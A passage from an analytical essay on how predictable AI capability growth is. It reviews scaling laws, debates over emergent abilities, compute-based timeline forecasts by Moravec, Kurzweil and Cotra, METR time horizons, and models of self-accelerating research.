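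OpenAI succeeded partly because it put much of its effort into training methods that behave predictably at every size, since it couldn't tune the largest run by trial and error. Less carefully trained models might not follow such a neat curve. Long extrapolations can also go wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on larger models than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power widened.

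Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave out most of what we want to know about a singularity. For example, nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether the model can do long division.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which performance hardly improved as models grew, then rose sharply. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. On one arithmetic test, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with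 about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

One of their cases shows that GPT-3's developers misjudged what more computing would do, even though they knew exactly how the model worked. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full size, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, using about eight times as much training compute.

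Someone who thinks a singularity is unpredictable would expect this pattern. The inputs grow smoothly and the loss falls smoothly, but the ability stays near zero and then appears.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. Suppose an answer consists of m tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if all of them are right. If the tokens are independent,

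P(whole answer correct) = p^m

For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The model's success rate rises from about 10% to 90%, while its per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, it would get about one answer in a thousand right and would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

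Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published leaps. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites an example from three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give the accuracy per digit, which is about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Despite the apparent leap in the original scores, accuracy per digit rises fairly steadily, by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 per doubling between the last two.

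Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by roughly how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but set many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied many of the claimed cases. Over 92 per cent of its emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough score.

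The experiments aren't enough to show that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", as a heading in the account of this work by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI put it. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six of the tasks, they saw the loss improve while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise.

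Some jumps also remain when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability they gave to the right answer, and still saw a jump. Forecasting marks on multiple-choice tests also requires forecasting the probabilities that models give to the wrong options, a complication identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model might raise the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 and still lose the mark because one wrong option has risen to 0.45.

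The all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A single wrong symbol can stop a program from running, and a single false step invalidates a proof. If an intelligence explosion requires machines that can finish long pieces of research without a fatal mistake, we need to forecast complete successes. We can do this from the accuracy per token with the formula above, but the formula magnifies errors in that accuracy. If we forecast 0.95, give or take 0.02, we should expect between 48 and 74 per cent of 10-token answers to be right. For 100-token answers, the range is from less than 0.1 per cent to nearly 5 per cent.

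OpenAI handled this by forecasting the logarithm of the success rate. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

−ln P = m × (−ln p)

The right-hand side is the number of tokens times the loss per token, so if the loss on these answers falls along a power law towards zero, −ln P does too. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and recorded the predictions before its training ended. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and shows the results for the third easiest, where the predictions were very accurate. They were almost as good for the other groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

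It left out the 15 hardest problems, however, because the method works only on problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. Hu and colleagues eased this limitation in 2024 with PassUntil, which lets a model keep trying until it succeeds and so can measure very low success rates. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes its resolution as effectively unlimited. But each attempt costs money, which limits the method in practice when a model would need a billion of them.

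OpenAI also reported a test, called Hindsight Neglect, where results from smaller models suggested the wrong prediction for GPT-4. A model has to judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Looking for early signs

Forecasting is hardest when every existing model scores no better than chance. Snell and colleagues got information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at an earlier stage than ordinary ones, and earlier still when given more examples. Researchers can therefore fine-tune on many examples and then on fewer, measure where success begins each time, and extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

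They assumed that the score stays flat until the loss L falls below a threshold T, and then rises in a straight line:

score = a · max(T − L, 0) + b

The threshold depends on n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

T(n) = k(ln n)^γ + c

They fitted these formulas to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, which had made almost no progress on the four chosen tasks, then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early they could have made the predictions, they repeated the fits without the best of the small models. They could predict the MMLU jump from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful one. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common sense.

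If each new model used four times as much computing as the last, that would give at most one generation's warning. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold range for an ability that had already begun to appear. An error of 0.1 can also matter more than its size suggests. When they applied the method to a difficult programming test, they predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss at that point was only about 0.15 below that of the existing 70-billion-parameter model. They had no larger model to test the prediction on.

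In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared the scores of 77 public models, from 21 families, on standard tests, without training any models themselves. Three underlying quantities accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and one of them, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone. Within each family, general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect line). Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

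Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how stronger models would do on several supposedly emergent tasks. Performance on these tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They also used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks that take many actions. They call this prediction precise, but it relied on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests rather than its inputs, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing GPT-4 used. Nobody could have had those scores before GPT-4 existed. The result shows that a model's abilities tend to rise together, so we can use some to predict others.

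Results from public models also call for caution. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that performance can look more predictable when developers have trained their models on the tasks in the tests.

Another approach is to look inside a network for changes that come before a leap. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a very small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but got most of the remaining sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed leap grokking.

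Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and worked out its method. It turns the two numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and in effect computes

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

for every possible answer c. This is largest when c is correct. The network combines five values of k, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in its outputs.

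They then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the jump in accuracy. The network had been developing its general method all along, and the jump came in a later phase, as it lost the memorised answers.

Nobody could have used these measures to predict the first leap, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. This is Broad's first-instance problem on a very small scale. However, once we have studied one case, we may be able to predict the next.

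*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting numbers. All of them learned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A model with this ability that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts B when A comes up again. To do this, a model must first develop a component that looks back at the previous token. The models developed this component in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977), and it typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15 per cent of training.

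The researchers then fixed their rule and tested it on models and data they hadn't used to develop it. The true time fell within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different language. They also tried to make the rule fail by using a language where looking back at the previous token is useful for other reasons. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs with models that couldn't acquire the ability, while a rule that used more of the mechanism gave none. So even a very reliable early sign can fail in new conditions if we don't understand why it works. The method covers only small models and abilities whose mechanisms researchers already know, and nobody knows the mechanism by which a machine would do original AI research.

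### How often do the forecasts hold?

Each of these successes involved a few chosen tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

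Small changes in the experiment could alter the result. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On another test, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train, and say that better techniques may make scaling laws reliable too.

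Later work is more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula accurately relates training compute to scores on standard tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts scores without assuming a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it hadn't been trained on. But an average over many tasks can hide a large error on an important one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes the overall record as mixed, with better scoring reducing the irregularities but not eliminating them.

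Some of the irregularity may be due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models of the same size could either solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting values, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper tracks ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to.

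If this holds for larger models, we can't say whether a particular run will succeed, but we may be able to estimate its chances, as with radioactive atoms. The first success anywhere could then be easier to predict than success in any one run. If each of ten independent runs had a 20 per cent chance of acquiring an ability, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An intelligence explosion might need only one.

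### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling these leaps emergence. Like Shalizi, they reserve the word for systems whose behavior can be predicted from a simpler description, and a leap in a test score doesn't establish that a model is such a system. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, but its sudden success isn't emergent.

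They also distinguish two ways complex behaviour arises. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed because simple atoms interact in simple ways, whereas language models, like brains and economies, take in a great deal of structure from outside. The more of the world human writing describes, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it can do so much.

This weakens the comparison between AI and the origin of life, because the early Earth had no library of instructions for making cells. It also makes the number of tokens a poor measure of the input, since a trillion tokens of weather reports would teach a model different things than a trillion tokens of mathematics. Krakauer and colleagues similarly note that a single quantity, such as temperature, usually controls a physical phase transition, while the "scale" of a language model stands for many quantities.

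The small network that learned to add looks like a good candidate for emergence by their definition, because it replaced thousands of memorised answers with a compact method that researchers can describe using five frequencies. Yet the change inside the network was gradual, and researchers could measure it before performance suddenly improved.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. They call a calculator capable, but reserve "intelligence" for solving many kinds of problem with a few adaptable ideas, which they think language models have not been shown to do. They still expect the models to surpass us in many capabilities, as calculators do in arithmetic. Capability might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, unless designing better machines requires intelligence in their stricter sense.

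### When the methods change

In all these experiments, researchers extrapolated within one family of methods. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models trained in the same way. Snell and colleagues used models of the standard design that differed mainly in size and amount of data, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other designs. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss predicts ability well as long as the training data stay the same.

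Developers often change their methods, and the effects can be large. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that further training after the main run, for example to make a model follow instructions, can substantially change its performance even when the main run uses the same computing power. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only when training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Someone who extrapolated from small models with ordinary prompts would have missed the improvement.

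Once researchers know about a technique, they may be able to predict its effects. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to forecast the gain that stronger models would get from writing out their reasoning. But they could make this forecast only because somebody had already thought of the technique, which is consistent with Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge.

The problem is more serious for a singularity than for the next language model, because an intelligence explosion would be driven by machines that keep inventing new methods. An experiment that holds the methods fixed can't measure how fast they would change. A more relevant test would be to fit a forecast to models built with one generation of methods, then check it, without adjustment, against models built with the next. Trends across released models provide a rough version of this test because they include the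 new methods developers adopted, but nobody controls the inputs.

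## Forecasts from computing power and trends, and how they fared

Since the 1970s, people have used the growth of computing power to predict when thinking machines will arrive. They estimate how much computation a mind needs, then project computing power forward to find the year it will reach that amount. Some of those years have passed and others are close, so we can check which parts of the method worked.

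### Reading a year off a curve

Suppose a mind needs R operations a second, the best computers perform H today, and computing power doubles every d years. The wait is then

T = d × log₂(R/H)

In August 1992, the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that a minority of the experts there thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes about 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 50, which gives dates of 2007 and 2042. The dates are only 35 years apart, although the estimates of the gap differ by a factor of ten million.

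The method's great attraction is that, while the doubling continues, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only five years. Errors in the doubling time matter more, since the larger gap would take 66 years to close at two years per doubling.

Vinge didn't apply this calculation to the larger gap. The formula treats the size of the gap and the speed of progress as independent, but he thought a larger gap could slow progress. If neurons were so powerful, he thought, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because machines would be too weak to automate the design work that further progress required. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

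### Moravec's retina

Most people at the workshop accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains how he made such estimates. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions for each comparable detection, so matching the retina takes

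1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his figure for the retina to 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. As a check, he considered Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, but he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, so the check is weak.

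He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ within a decade, but thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. He therefore estimated when that much computing would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s.

His earlier dates had been quite different, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts:

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | How and when people could have them |
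|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold. With computing power doubling every 18 months, that should have delayed his forecast date by only about ten years, but he moved it more than forty years later. Most of the delay came because he gave up hope that anyone would pay for a large machine.

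Moravec forecast hardware well. Several supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, and by the mid-2020s a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 could do about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. He was wrong about who would pay. Companies now train language models on some of the largest and most expensive computer installations in the world, because they can copy a trained model and sell its services to millions of people. He came close to seeing this in 1998, when he described large factory computers that would train programs and copy the results into many cheap robots, but he didn't use the idea to revise his date.

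In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots running 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected the hardware to become cheap.

### Kurzweil's 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match that rate by about 2020. He expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In 2020, $1,000 bought roughly a hundredth of the computing power he had expected.

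Kurzweil got the year 2045 from a separate calculation. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by then. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ operations a second each year. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each make 10²⁶, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains together. He thought a change of that size deserved to be called a singularity. If he had chosen a factor of a million instead, his curve would have given a date seven or eight years earlier.

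Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls questioning Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. He asked why the curve should continue unchanged for decades after machines matched people, since machines that thought thousands of times faster could presumably also do research faster. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep the curve on track. I think Yudkowsky was right to be unconvinced. Human researchers had produced the trend, so we shouldn't expect the same slope once something very different is doing the research.

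### Cotra's anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one. She used several methods, which she called biological anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another added up all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them. The middle of the resulting range was roughly 10³⁵ operations using the methods of 2020, about a trillion times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

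She then projected how fast developers would close the gap. Her report estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

The blogger Scott Alexander went back to the forecast six years later. As Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains, the important quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the current methods use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, it actually grew 10.7 times a year. A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a gap of twelve powers of ten:

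12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

These give 2042 and 2032, counting from 2020. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. If we correct only that number, effective compute grows about 8.3 times a year and the wait is 13 years. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

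Alexander takes some comfort from this, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that looks good today. John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got a forecast of 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

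Both verdicts seem premature to me. We can compare the growth forecast with six years of actual growth, but we can't check the 10³⁵ figure until someone has trained such a system. The revised date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but their agreement doesn't confirm it.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The most important reason was that she changed the event she was forecasting. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a scientist does, but came to think that automating most of AI research would be enough.

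### What the curve leaves out

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because the computation a mind requires isn't fixed. It depends on how much people know about building minds. Write H(t) for the computing power available at time t, k(t) for what people know by then, and R(k) for the computation they need if they know k. AGI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ R(k(t))

We have a graph of H, but not of k or R. The brain shows only how much computation evolution needed using its own methods, which are very different from ours. Yudkowsky compares this with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

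The comparison is a little unfair, because computation is a useful measure within a given method. Language models' errors, for example, fall predictably as developers use more computation. But we can't use this pattern to convert a brain's computation into a machine's, which is the step Yudkowsky objects to.

Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by letting the computing requirement halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered that this has an absurd implication: someone using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of a decade later. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Later research supports him. Alexander reports that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, so no single rate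 describes how the requirement falls.

Cotra argued in her report that her estimate could be useful even if developers never took the route she described. By the time someone can afford to train a mind by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. On this reading, her date is closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work at all, and if it doesn't, her date no longer sets a limit.

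Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods well before 2050. Alexander thinks no change on that scale had occurred by early 2026, although from about 2024 developers gained a good deal by letting models compute for longer before answering. Forecasters now favour earlier dates than Cotra's, as Yudkowsky expected, but mainly because existing methods improved so quickly.

Yudkowsky is confident that people will eventually build AGI, since brains show that the problem has a solution and the amount of hardware required falls as knowledge grows, but he doubts that anyone can predict its arrival more than about two years ahead. He includes himself among those whose forecasts failed, because in 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself.

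He also cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, by which every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, 32 years away when she wrote, fits the law, but Moravec predicted ten years in 1974, and many current forecasts are for less than ten. If the law held, the predicted date would have moved from the 2020s to the 2050s between the 1990s and today. Instead, many of today's forecasts fall close to the years that Vinge and Kurzweil named.

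### Choosing a curve

Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, objected to how forecasters choose what to measure. He wrote that people had once plotted population and, when its growth slowed, turned to energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He argued that whatever is rising fastest gets the most attention, often shortly before it peaks, and that all earlier history then looks like preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

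A curve that fits its data well can still be wrong outside their range. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the amount of working DNA in major groups of organisms against the time when each group appeared. It doubled about every 376 million years. Extended back to a single pair of DNA letters, the line reaches 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began somewhere else. The early rate could just as easily have been different, and we can't determine from the line which explanation is right.

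The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the curve behind the singularity is already bending. In a 2002 article he listed 28 turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used the list as evidence of accelerating change. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compares two curves fitted to these data. One is exponential and the other is logistic, an S-shape with a ceiling L and a midpoint m:

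y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost exactly exponential. When the quantity has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, the two curves differ by only about 5 per cent. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high. Two forecasters using different curves can therefore fit the same early data equally well and make very different predictions.

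Modis's exponential curve predicted new turning points in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but by his count none occurred. His logistic curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. He deserves credit for giving dates, but he also decides what counts as a turning point, and he requires something as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Someone who thinks language models qualify would judge the two curves differently. We can also learn little about computing power from his result, because computing power kept growing throughout the years in which he found no turning points.

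Moravec answered people who expected that growth to stop with an example from the mid-1970s. The smallest details on chips were then about 3 micrometres across, and experienced engineers published many articles explaining why progress would soon end. Progress then sped up, because laboratories had already found solutions that production engineers had barely noticed. This is a good reason to distrust announcements that a trend is over, though the next obstacle may not have a solution.

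### A steady index and a sudden score

Many forecasters now track what AI systems can do as well as how much computing power they use. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch says the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, uses a rate of 15 points a year.

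Some abilities improved much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reports a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, 30.2 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day in September with different supporting software, but 62.7 per cent is the figure comparable with the earlier ones. At its usual rate, the index would have risen by only seven or eight points in those six months.

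A believer in emergence would expect this pattern, in which the total changes smoothly while one part leaps. But the leap looks more regular if we convert the scores to odds. A score of 0.5 per cent means odds of 1 to 199, and the later scores mean odds of about 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July, and grew at about the same rate from July to September.

I wouldn't put much weight on three results from different models, especially since I chose the scale after seeing them. In March there was hardly any trend to extend, because every model scored close to zero. By late July, someone who extended the trend in the odds would have forecast the September score quite well. So the jump was hard to foresee from the index and the first results, but not from the results available by late July.

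### When the tasks run out

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

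In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. So the published trend stops there, and we can't tell from it whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

If the horizon really was 16 hours and kept doubling, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, after 3.4 more doublings. That would take 10 months at the fastest rate and 22 at the slowest. The rate matters more over longer periods. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and concluded that models would do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in four years. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives less than three years. The post did not express much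 confidence in extrapolating so far, partly because the growth of computing power might slow down before then.

### Forecasters against results

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with detailed predictions for the following years, which it has since graded itself. By August 2026 it judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but badly on China, where it predicted that the government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of that year.

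Some of the shortfall came from the starting point, because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its study of the question at the time.

Other experts have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among the forecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

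The AI Futures Project expects its own milestone, the Automated Coder, much sooner. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Brendan Halstead, one of the Project's forecasters, found that their model gave a 70 per cent chance of this by January 2030, but he thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60. An Automated Coder would be far less capable than the institute's AGI, which explains part of the twenty-year difference. The Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any delay that governments might impose.

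### Which level would matter?

If the top score on the Epoch index keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will reach about 212 in September 2029. The best model would then be slightly further above GPT-6 Astra than Astra is above GPT-4. This is a reasonable forecast from the trend, but nobody knows whether a model at 212, or one at 180, could design better models than people can. The index compares models with one another, and no model has yet set off an intelligence explosion that would show at what score one happens.

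Moravec and Kurzweil took their thresholds from the brain. The AI Futures Project originally took its threshold from time horizons. It still uses that method, but considers it serviceable with serious weaknesses, partly because it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If U is today's uplift, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the time to reach a target U\* is

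T = d × log₂((U\* − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the Project's forecasters, estimates that U is 2, d is 5 months and U\* is 20, which gives about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. But U, today's uplift, is very uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4. The wait would be 33 months if U were 1.2 and 13 months if it were 4.

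The Project's other two methods, which use time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their choices.

If uplift kept growing, a mistake about the target would matter little, since doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. The greater risk is that uplift stops growing before reaching the target. The Project's full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If people still had to do 5 per cent of the work at their present speed, and the AI couldn't work at the same time, the total speed-up could never exceed 20, however fast the AI became.

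## Models of research that speeds itself up

Yudkowsky argued against Kurzweil that a trend produced by human researchers need not continue at the same rate once machines do the research. Economists model this situation with an equation that can produce runaway growth from ordinary inputs, without anything emergent. Whether it does depends on a few numbers that researchers are now trying to measure.

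### An equation for research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research adds to a stock of ideas. To apply it to AI, let S be the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. If we choose a convenient unit of time,

dS/dt = R^a × S^(1−b)

The exponent a is usually no more than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If a is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, making the software four times as good halves the percentage by which the same researchers improve it each year.

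With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate falls if b is above zero. Companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

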